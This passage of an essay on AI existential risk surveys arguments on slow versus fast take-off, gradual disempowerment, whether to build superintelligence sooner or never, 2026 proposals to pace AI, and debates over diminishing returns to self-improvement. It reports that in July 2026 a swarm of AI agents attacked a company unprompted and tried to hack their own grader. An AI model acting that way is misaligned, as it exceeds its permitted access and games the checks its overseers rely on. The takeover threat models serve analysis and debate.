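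A slow transition also gives more people the chance to build a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky compared a world with many independent superintelligences to turning over cards from a pack, where the ace of spades eventually comes up. If each of a hundred powerful AIs has a 1% chance of having lethal goals, the chance that at least one does is 63%. One such AI would probably be fatal if attack is much easier than defence at that level of technology. If defence is as easy as attack, the other AIs might contain the dangerous one, provided their own goals are sound. Copies of one design, or AIs trained in the same way, might share the same fault.

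Bostrom's list already included a slow disaster that involved no attack by machines. In the whimper he took most seriously, posthuman beings compete and evolve, and those that spend everything on growth and reproduction gradually displace those that still care about the things people value. He described a related case in which colonists race one another across space and use up its resources on the way. Either process could take a very long time but might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so the choices that make it inevitable could come early, while everything still seemed to be going well.

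In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that society might lose control over its future even without a sudden take-off. Machines would become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and these measures would slowly diverge from what people want. He also feared that systems which happened to seek influence would spread through the economy, until a shock caused many of them to fail at once and people found they could not manage without the systems.

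Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even this much misbehaviour may not be necessary. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, they have less reason to do so. Each decision to replace a person may be reasonable, and anyone who refuses may lose to a competitor who does not. People might eventually be unable to get what they need to live, even though no machine set out to harm them.

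In these accounts, the obstacle is a lack of will or coordination rather than a lack of time. People could see the change coming and would have years to respond, but each company or country would have a reason to let somebody else go first. Extinction is much less certain in this case than it would be if a paperclip maker had already won, because voters, workers and governments would all have strong reasons to intervene as things got worse, and some of them would still have the power to do it. A slow transition could also leave people alive but permanently without influence, which Bostrom's definition would count as an existential disaster.

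## Whether to build it sooner, later or never

Around 2000, many people who thought a superintelligence could kill everyone still wanted one built as soon as possible. They believed that other new technologies were about to put everybody in danger, and that a mind far beyond the human level would be the best protection.

### The race against nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999, revised through 2000) described how a small group could create a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one such mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He considered AI the best route to success and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure, so he concluded that AI had to come first.

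He feared war more than accidents. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack. He believed nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely, and that the new weapons would lack them. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how the chaos would unfold and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. Even so, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in 1999 he expected a nanotechnological catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction at 70% or more.

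Yudkowsky set his deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and guessed 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. AI would therefore arrive ten years too late to precede nanotechnology. He thought uploading could not possibly catch up, but AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, so he set a target of 2010 for AI and preferred 2005. He called the dates his best guesses. If nanotechnology was really fifty years away, there was no need to hurry AI to arrive before it.

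He thought a mind was too complex for any single project to afford to build. The group would therefore release a basic AI architecture as open-source software and promote it to businesses as a tool for finding bugs and making programming cheaper. Companies that adopted it would pay for much of its development. A program that understood other programs would also be a step towards one that could redesign itself. Eventually, a nonprofit institute would rent supercomputers to run what he called the Last Program. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with one developer working on the Flare programming language and himself on the AI.

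Yudkowsky also planned for hostile laws. He said the group should keep copies of its work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or China. If governments banned AI, the project might have to go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. He thought that if the project could reach the singularity without becoming a public issue, maybe it should. His rules forbade lying to readers but allowed introductory articles to leave out the most alarming parts. A few people would therefore have made a decision for six billion others, most of whom would not have known about it. He thought the ethical question was "somewhat moot", because word would get out anyway.

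In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted plans ready for a space colony so that some people would survive a war. He also proposed what he considered the most effective preparation, which was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance. It would run on the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities.

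Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got. This was easier to accept for someone who believed, as he had in the 1990s, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out the right thing to do. Without that belief, the brute-force AI looks like one of the plan's most dangerous ideas, because its makers would be starting a mind they barely understood during an emergency.

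In a note added later to *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called much of the plan obsolete. After he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he came to think that a private team might build a seed AI without first creating an industry, and the institute dropped the open-source approach. He attributed these changes to a better understanding of seed AI, which he now thought might take fewer resources, and did not mention safety. *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, made benevolent goals a central part of the design. The institute still wanted to move quickly, but it now worried about other AI projects as well as nanotechnology, because a careless team might finish first.

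### Bostrom on the order of arrival

Bostrom also considered the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a greater danger than superintelligence. Someone could release bacteria-sized machines that fed on organic matter and copied themselves until they destroyed the biosphere. Such machines seemed much easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so there would probably be a period when a single attack could succeed. Inspectors would have no rare isotopes or large factories to look for. Even if defences came in time, two rival states might each have a strong reason to strike first.

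Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and possibly their order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous gap between attack and defence in nanotechnology by speeding up the field. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

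In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks at some point. If they face those risks before nanotechnology arrives and survive, the superintelligence can protect them from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk is probably lowest if superintelligence arrives as soon as possible, provided its makers take great care.

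Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology is sound if the risk from superintelligence stays the same, but a team racing against a deadline has less time to get the goals right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 30% chance of killing everyone if it comes first, and superintelligence has a 20% chance whenever it comes. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%. But if rushing raises the risk from superintelligence to 44%, the chance of survival is 56% in either order. If the risk from nanotechnology is only 5%, the advantage of building superintelligence first disappears when rushing raises its risk from 20% to 24%.

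Bostrom could not accept "never" as an answer, because his definition of existential disaster included a permanent halt to technological development. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is good enough could reject that part of the definition, and would then have less reason to risk building a superintelligence.

### The case for giving up the research

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, asked people to stop developing technologies he considered too dangerous. He had written much of an important version of the Unix operating system, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of computers. He dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which Joy thought understated the dangers.

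Joy's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. He worried about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because they could all copy themselves, so that one harmful organism could become billions, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to use the new technologies, which would let small groups cause mass destruction. His account of the danger from robots drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior machines to outcompete people for energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy thought computers powerful enough for such machines might exist by 2030.

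Joy considered other ways to avoid the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. That left *relinquishment*, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the decision of the United States to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The US had recognised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

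The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret programme in breach of it, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system. Joy knew that verification would be hard, and harder still for technologies that companies develop for profit. He called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists brave enough to report violations. He did not specify which research would have to stop.

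Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and criticizing him for ignoring earlier work on the subject. Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously than his reputation suggests, but he argued that giving up broad areas of technology would require a nearly totalitarian state, deprive people of cures, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have most of the expertise. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on nanomachines that can self-replicate in the natural environment.

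Kurzweil pointed out that defences against computer viruses had kept up fairly well without anyone banning software. The comparison is a little too comforting because, as Joy had already observed, a program that copies itself can at worst disable a machine or a network, while the new technologies could do the same kind of damage in the physical world. The biosphere also could not be restored from a backup, as a company's files can be after an attack.

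Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who built hardware for evolving artificial neural networks, expected the disagreement to end in war. He set out this forecast in essays and then in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, using "artilect" to mean an artificial intellect vastly superior to people. "Cosmists" would regard building artilects as humanity's highest purpose, while "Terrans" would think the risk of extinction unacceptable. The Terrans would have to attack before artilects existed, because afterwards it would be too late. De Garis predicted the war would come in the second half of the twenty-first century and kill billions. He sided with the Cosmists, though the prospect troubled him.

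De Garis arrived at his forecast of billions of deaths partly by extending the rising death tolls of past wars, which is a poor way to predict a particular war. The forecast also assumes a soft take-off, because two sides large enough for such a war could form only if people had years to watch the machines improve. In a hard take-off, the matter might be settled before most people had an opinion. But de Garis did ask what would happen if one side meant to enforce a ban and the other would not obey it.

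### Bans, dangers and delay

| | Can a ban hold? | Which danger is greatest? | Does delay help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | No, the work would move abroad | Nanotechnology | No, nanotechnology would come first |
| Bostrom, 2002–03 | Not reliably, if the technology is valuable and easy to hide | Nanotechnology, with superintelligence close behind | Only as far as great care requires it |
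| Joy, 2000 | Yes, with inspections and a code of conduct | Anything that copies itself | Yes, and some research should stop |
| Kurzweil | Only a narrow one | Misuse by a few people, at first of biotechnology | No, it also delays defences and cures |

Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban. Bostrom suggested a more useful test, based on how much harm a single violation would do. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer works well enough even if some factories violate it. One violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. The same would be true of a ban on superintelligence if the first superintelligence could defeat everyone else.

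But enforcing a ban also depends on how easily people can hide the work. In 2000, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with rented computers, which an inspector would have little hope of finding. By 2026, the most capable AI models required huge data centres of specialised chips that only a few factories could make. That should make a ban easier to enforce than any of these writers expected, at least until better algorithms let people build equally capable models with much less hardware.

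Yudkowsky later reversed his position. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Bostrom had taken a similar position on nanotechnology in 2002. He thought that if a state refused to accept controls on machines that could build destructive replicators, and persuasion failed, other states would have a duty to use force. Both proposals accept some risk of war to prevent extinction, so they are defensible only if the danger is very probable and the ban would otherwise fail.

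Yudkowsky's case for haste also depended on how soon nanotechnology might cause a catastrophe. His window for such a catastrophe ended in 2015 without one. Other dangers remain, including engineered disease, but they are less urgent. If they add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than that. By Yudkowsky's 1999 figures, the same delay could have been fatal.

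Whether a delay makes AI safer depends on what people do with the time. In 2000, researchers had no general-purpose AI to test their ideas about goals on, so they would have spent extra years mainly on theory. Computers would also have become faster in those years, and a careless team could have used them to build an AI it understood less well.

### The argument over pace in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used a similar argument to explain why he now wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. He believed one or two extra years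 could greatly reduce the risk if they were spent on *alignment*, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with equally bad goals could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

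He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, these governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would partly solve Joy's problem of verification, because they can check what a company does without making its secrets public.

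Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk also supported the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make misuse harder but do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

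President Trump refused the proposal. Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses illustrate Vinge's point about competition.

Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, which is why he also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Under that condition, if the American lead is nine months and alignment needs two years, the companies cannot wait long enough unless China slows down too. A shared slowdown would also benefit companies that are already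 ahead, because others would find it harder to catch up by taking risks, though this does not make the reasons for it wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, regulate the pace of the most advanced AI, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In 2000, Yudkowsky had hoped to start recursive self-improvement within ten years and planned to leave the country if a law got in the way.

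## The objection that improvements get harder to find

Amodei wants speed limits because he expects self-improvement to accelerate. That will happen only if a better designer finds the next improvement more easily. Each new designer is more capable than the last, but its task may also be harder, because people usually make the easy improvements first. If difficulty rises faster than ability, each round takes longer than the one before, and the process slows down even without legal limits.

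### Doubts in 1998 and 2000

Members of the Extropians list spent two weeks of September 1998 discussing Vinge's essay. Hanson thought people who expected an explosion pictured a single engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. They assumed this job stays equally hard as the engineer improves, so each 1% gain comes sooner than the last.

Hanson expected improvements to get harder to find as the engineer used up the easy ones. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because the chips they designed had also become more complicated.

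Most of these examples involve little feedback. A student doesn't use what she has learned to redesign her memory. The chip engineers are a better test, because faster chips did help them design faster chips. Hanson used this case against Yudkowsky's doubling argument in an email exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He did not think the doubling time of computer power had shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, and he asked whether anyone had figures. If the number of researchers doubled next year, he wrote, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve. Damien Sullivan, another list member, added that people already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He saw no reason why this loop should become explosive rather than exponential.

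Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the doubling series as an illustration of positive feedback, and conceded that nothing justified assuming an eighteen-month doubling time forever. He still believed that once technology can raise intelligence, positive feedback will vastly speed up progress. But feedback that is too weak dies out, as in a nuclear reactor.

They also disagreed about what an improvement in AI would look like. Hanson thought AI progress depended on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to collect, while Yudkowsky expected a few big wins. John Clark asked what would happen if machines found the small insights at an astronomical rate. Hanson answered that this might well speed up progress, but that the whole dispute was about how much.

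Vinge took the possibility of a stall seriously. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard take-off first and no singularity at all second. In the second scenario, the singularity does not happen because people "never figure out how to get beyond software engineering" and fail to manage complexity.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued for something like that second outcome in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, but programmers were hardly getting better at writing software. Programs grew slower and more bloated until they used up the extra power of new machines. His laptop had taken about an hour to index its files ten years earlier, but he had to leave his new, much faster laptop running overnight to do the same job.

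Lanier's first reason was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the data, a computer that is a hundred times faster still takes a hundred times as long to process a hundred times the data. His second was that different parts of a machine improve at different rates, so the slowest part limits the whole machine. His third was that large programs fill up with old code that breaks when anyone changes it. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved.

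A defender of seed AI could reply that a program able to rewrite itself would remove its bad code. Lanier had reason to doubt this, because in every system he knew of, the parts that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers can write a small web application quickly because the browser and the operating system underneath stay the same. A program that changed the code at its base would have to repair everything that depended on it.

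Lanier saw no evidence that faster chips could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In a postscript that November, he denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inevitably speeding up. He was too pessimistic about neural networks. He dismissed the idea that one might grow large enough, thanks to Moore's Law, to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Large language models are neural networks that improved greatly as they grew, and they now write a lot of software. But they needed new ideas as well as new chips, so his more general point that computing power does not turn into intelligence by itself has held up better.

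### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, rewrote Good's argument so that a critic could see exactly which step to deny. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than any person. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

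1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises hold, there will be AI++. Each applies only if nothing interferes, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than a prediction of a hard take-off.

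He supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers can nearly always improve a working program or training method. This isn't true of every route to AI. Copying a human brain more and more accurately, for instance, wouldn't by itself produce anything more intelligent than the original.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. At this rate, intelligence reaches a hundred times the human level in 49 generations.

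Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10% might allow the next machine a gain of only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Gains that shrink more slowly can be almost as limiting. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

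Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. He argues that even among people, fairly small differences in ability have large effects on what they design. Turing, for example, helped develop the computer, while the average person has designed nothing of comparable importance. Chalmers adds that even a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

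The comparison with Turing gives the thesis only modest support. It shows that a better mind can produce far more than an ordinary one at a single moment in history. But the thesis concerns a chain in which each designer must build a successor that surpasses it by as much as it surpassed its predecessor, and Turing did not design anyone more intelligent than himself. It is also hard to say how much of his advantage came from ability, since most people have never tried to invent a computer and did not have his education.

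Chalmers points out that because intelligence has no agreed scale, the thesis can also be true on one scale and false on another. He therefore asks for a scale that fits people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. But that sense is vague, and nobody can check whether a machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than the last. He needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

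A journal later published 26 commentaries on the paper. Chalmers wrote in his 2012 reply that he felt "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, although he had called it perhaps the most promising point of attack.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Vinge had compared a person trying to understand a superhuman mind to a goldfish trying to understand a person. Hanson objected in 1998 that this comparison ranks all minds on a single scale, while psychology and computer science describe many separate abilities. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they seem to lack abstract thought altogether, and that people who can think abstractly can understand a good deal about minds that are better than theirs at many things. If there are many abilities, a machine could improve enormously at one and stay ordinary at the rest.

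Chalmers tries to restate the argument for an intelligence explosion so that it survives this objection. Suppose that anyone with more of some ability, which he calls G, can build systems with proportionately more of it. Programming might be an example. Suppose also that another ability, H, rises with G, even if only slightly. H can be anything people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. If people can build systems that exceed them in G, then both G and H explode.

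This version requires a link between the two abilities for every H that matters, but it does not require intelligence to be a single thing. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, though psychologists disagree about what this shows. Deep Blue showed that machines need not follow this pattern. The extinction argument requires abilities such as planning, persuasion and practical science, so an explosion in programming skill alone would not be enough to support it.

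Chalmers's partial answer is that the system at the centre of the explosion needn't have H itself, provided it gets better at building other systems that do. For example, a brilliant programmer with no political sense might write a program that has plenty. But a system building such programs would need some way to tell a good politician from a bad one, which is harder for it to check than whether code runs.

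Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence from knowledge and from control (the actions a system is able and allowed to take). In his model, two researchers know the same facts and choose which hypothesis to test next. A researcher picks the best hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *p* of the hypotheses are worth testing, the chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)*p*.

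A perfect researcher has a β of 1. If an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and only 1% of the hypotheses are good, the perfect researcher finds the next good one about nine times as fast. If half are good, the perfect researcher is only 1.8 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed ten times, the ratio of the two values of β, however hard the field is.

The cap is partly a result of how Luuk defines intelligence. His researchers choose from the same list, and β can't go above 1, so none of them can think of a hypothesis that the others would never have considered. When believers in an explosion talk about a smarter designer, they usually mean one who can. But the model does describe much of AI researchers' daily work, which is choosing among many plausible changes and trying them. For that kind of work, better judgement stops helping once a researcher no longer wastes many tests.

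### Research that needs more and more people

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he gives five reasons to doubt the rate of growth that the hypothesis requires.

Thorstad says the claim that intelligence will grow explosively is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Most kinds of growth are far too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, it doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad wants strong grounds for believing that such growth would last through several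 orders of magnitude, because fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reaches infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion.

This is a fair demand to make of Bostrom's curve. It has less force against Chalmers, who allows decades for each step, or against someone who thinks a tenfold improvement in a few months would be dangerous enough. Thorstad also softened his own claim. The abstract of his working paper, Thorstad (2022), called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", which means that an explosion probably won't happen. The published version calls them "undersupported", which means only that supporters have not shown that an explosion will happen.

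His next reason, which Hanson had also given, is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are cleverer and deeper down. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

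In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided the figures that Hanson had asked for by calculating how much research it took to keep Moore's Law going. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies put eighteen times as much effort into research. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable and sees no reason why AI research should be different.

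The chip figures show that Hanson was right to doubt that each doubling takes the same amount of work, but not that self-improvement would have slowed to a stop. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more work than the one before. Self-improvement slows down only if each doubling of quality takes more than twice as much work as the last. On these numbers, the returns to research, *r*, were about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

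Chip research did not accelerate explosively, because faster chips only gave the engineers better tools. If each doubling in speed had also doubled the number of engineers, and nothing else had slowed their work, the doublings would have come faster and faster, even as ideas got harder to find. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Whether one occurs depends on how steeply productivity falls compared with how much each improvement helps further research.

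The figures for drugs are less encouraging for believers in an intelligence explosion. A new drug does not make the next one easier to discover in the way that better AI might help with AI research, and a fortyfold rise in the cost per drug is a steep fall in research productivity. These figures are hard to turn into a value of *r* because they count drugs, not doublings. Only data about AI can settle whether AI research is more like research on chips or on drugs.

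Thorstad's three remaining reasons concern bottlenecks, physical limits, and the mistake of treating computing power as intelligence. If the two were the same, fifty years of computing power doubling every two years would have made machines about 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make such a claim both true and frightening. The same caution applies to estimates of *r*, because "twice as good" often means that the software does the same job with half the computing power.

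### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky gave his most careful reply to objections of this kind in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He agreed that the question is how much further improvement a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He thought that data from chip companies couldn't answer this directly, because the researchers' brains had stayed the same, and that adding more people was a poor substitute for making each of them more intelligent.

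He therefore looked at a case in which brains did improve. If each increase in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last, natural selection should have needed far longer for the later ones. But the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus* took something like two million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about the same time, rather than ten times as long. Natural selection itself did not improve during this period, because early humans were not using their growing brains to redesign themselves. He reasoned that if an unchanging process can keep producing large gains at a steady pace, a process that becomes more intelligent with every gain should speed up.

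This is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level, but it is weaker than it looks, because elapsed time is a poor measure of how strongly selection favored intelligence. Early humans competed with one another, and once intelligence strongly affected who had children, selection for it may have grown stronger. If so, the later steps could have been harder without taking longer.

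It is also uncertain how much of the achievement came from better brains. Hanson had argued in 1998 that the decisive step was general language, which let people pass on what others had discovered. A modern child raised without culture would not invent farming. Some of the large gain that seems to come from a modest change in the brain may come from thousands of years of shared knowledge, and an AI that can read the internet already has much of that knowledge.

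Finally, Yudkowsky's argument makes it less likely that difficulty rises sharply just below the human level, but it leaves open what happens above that level, which is the range in dispute. Human brains stopped getting bigger long ago. They may have reached limits that don't apply to machines, such as the width of the birth canal and the amount of food a brain uses, or the gains from a bigger brain may have become too small to outweigh the drawbacks. We can't determine which from the fossil record alone.

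### Attempts to measure the feedback

Data about AI research itself would be more useful than comparisons with chips or fossils. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tried to collect some in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, from thinking up questions to testing a new model, and ask whether progress could keep accelerating if these systems improved only software and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

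They compare how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has been growing. They draw on several areas of machine learning and computer science for the first rate, and approximate the second by the number of human researchers. In a hypothetical example, if the software doubled in quality every nine months and the number of researchers doubled every twelve, *r* would be 12 divided by 9, or about 1.3.

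Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. In their model, the first AI systems able to automate the research could produce far more advanced ones within months. They think there are plausible workarounds for the delays caused by experiments and training runs. The finding is far from certain, since Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r* covers both progress that soon stalls and progress that takes off at once.

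The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2026. They compared AI progress with research spending and found that each unit of progress had cost more than the one before. Using an economic model of self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. This conclusion alone does not rule out an explosion, because ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays well above 1, as happened with chips. But if it is right, AI research is not an exception to Thorstad's rule.

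One reason for the disagreement is that spending and the number of researchers have grown at different rates. AI companies have spent enormous sums on chips, and they use much of that computing power for experiments. Suppose, in the invented example, that spending doubles every six months. The same nine-month doubling in quality then gives an *r* of about 0.7 when measured against spending, instead of 1.3 when measured against the number of researchers. Anyone who believes that new ideas come mainly from researchers' thinking will prefer the higher figure. If the ideas depend just as much on running larger experiments, using the higher figure means crediting researchers with progress that came from the additional chips.

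The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of research effort. Thousands of people have joined the field, and many are less experienced than the pioneers or duplicate one another's work. If they add little, useful effort has grown more slowly than the head count, and the true *r* is higher than it seems. Software quality is just as hard to measure. Researchers can measure how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result, but they can't as easily measure the value of a method that does something no earlier one could do with any amount of computing power.

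Estimates also differ because they apply to different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback at that time was too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger. Eth and Davidson's estimate applies once AI does all the research, so the two are compatible. While people still do much of the research, total output grows much less than twofold when the quality of AI doubles. If output grows by only 23%, which is about 0.3 of a doubling, and *r* is 1.2, the strength of the feedback is 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36, and each gain leads to a smaller one. At the same *r*, the feedback passes 1 when a doubling of quality brings about 0.83 of a doubling in output. A company could therefore see weak feedback for years and still cross the threshold as it hands over the last parts of the work to AI.

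How much useful research an AI contributes also depends on whether it can recognise a good idea. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that language models have made proposals very easy to generate, so the bottleneck is now checking them. If the same kind of model makes the proposal, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may show only that the proposals fit the model's own standards better. Improvement requires a test that can prove the model wrong, such as a measurement, an experiment or a formal proof, though Zenil and colleagues don't think a person has to run it. On their account, a thousandfold increase in proposals is not a thousandfold increase in research, and a calculation of *r* that treats it as one will exaggerate the feedback.

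### How much depends on which side of 1

An *r* of 1 in theory separates two completely different futures, but values close to 1 on either side lead to much the same future for quite a while. Suppose that AI has taken over all the research, that the first doubling of software quality takes one month, and that only the difficulty of the work affects how long later doublings take.

| *r* | Second doubling takes | First four doublings take | First ten doublings take |
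|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 months | 34 months | About 1,500 years |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 15 months | 85 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 14.5 months |
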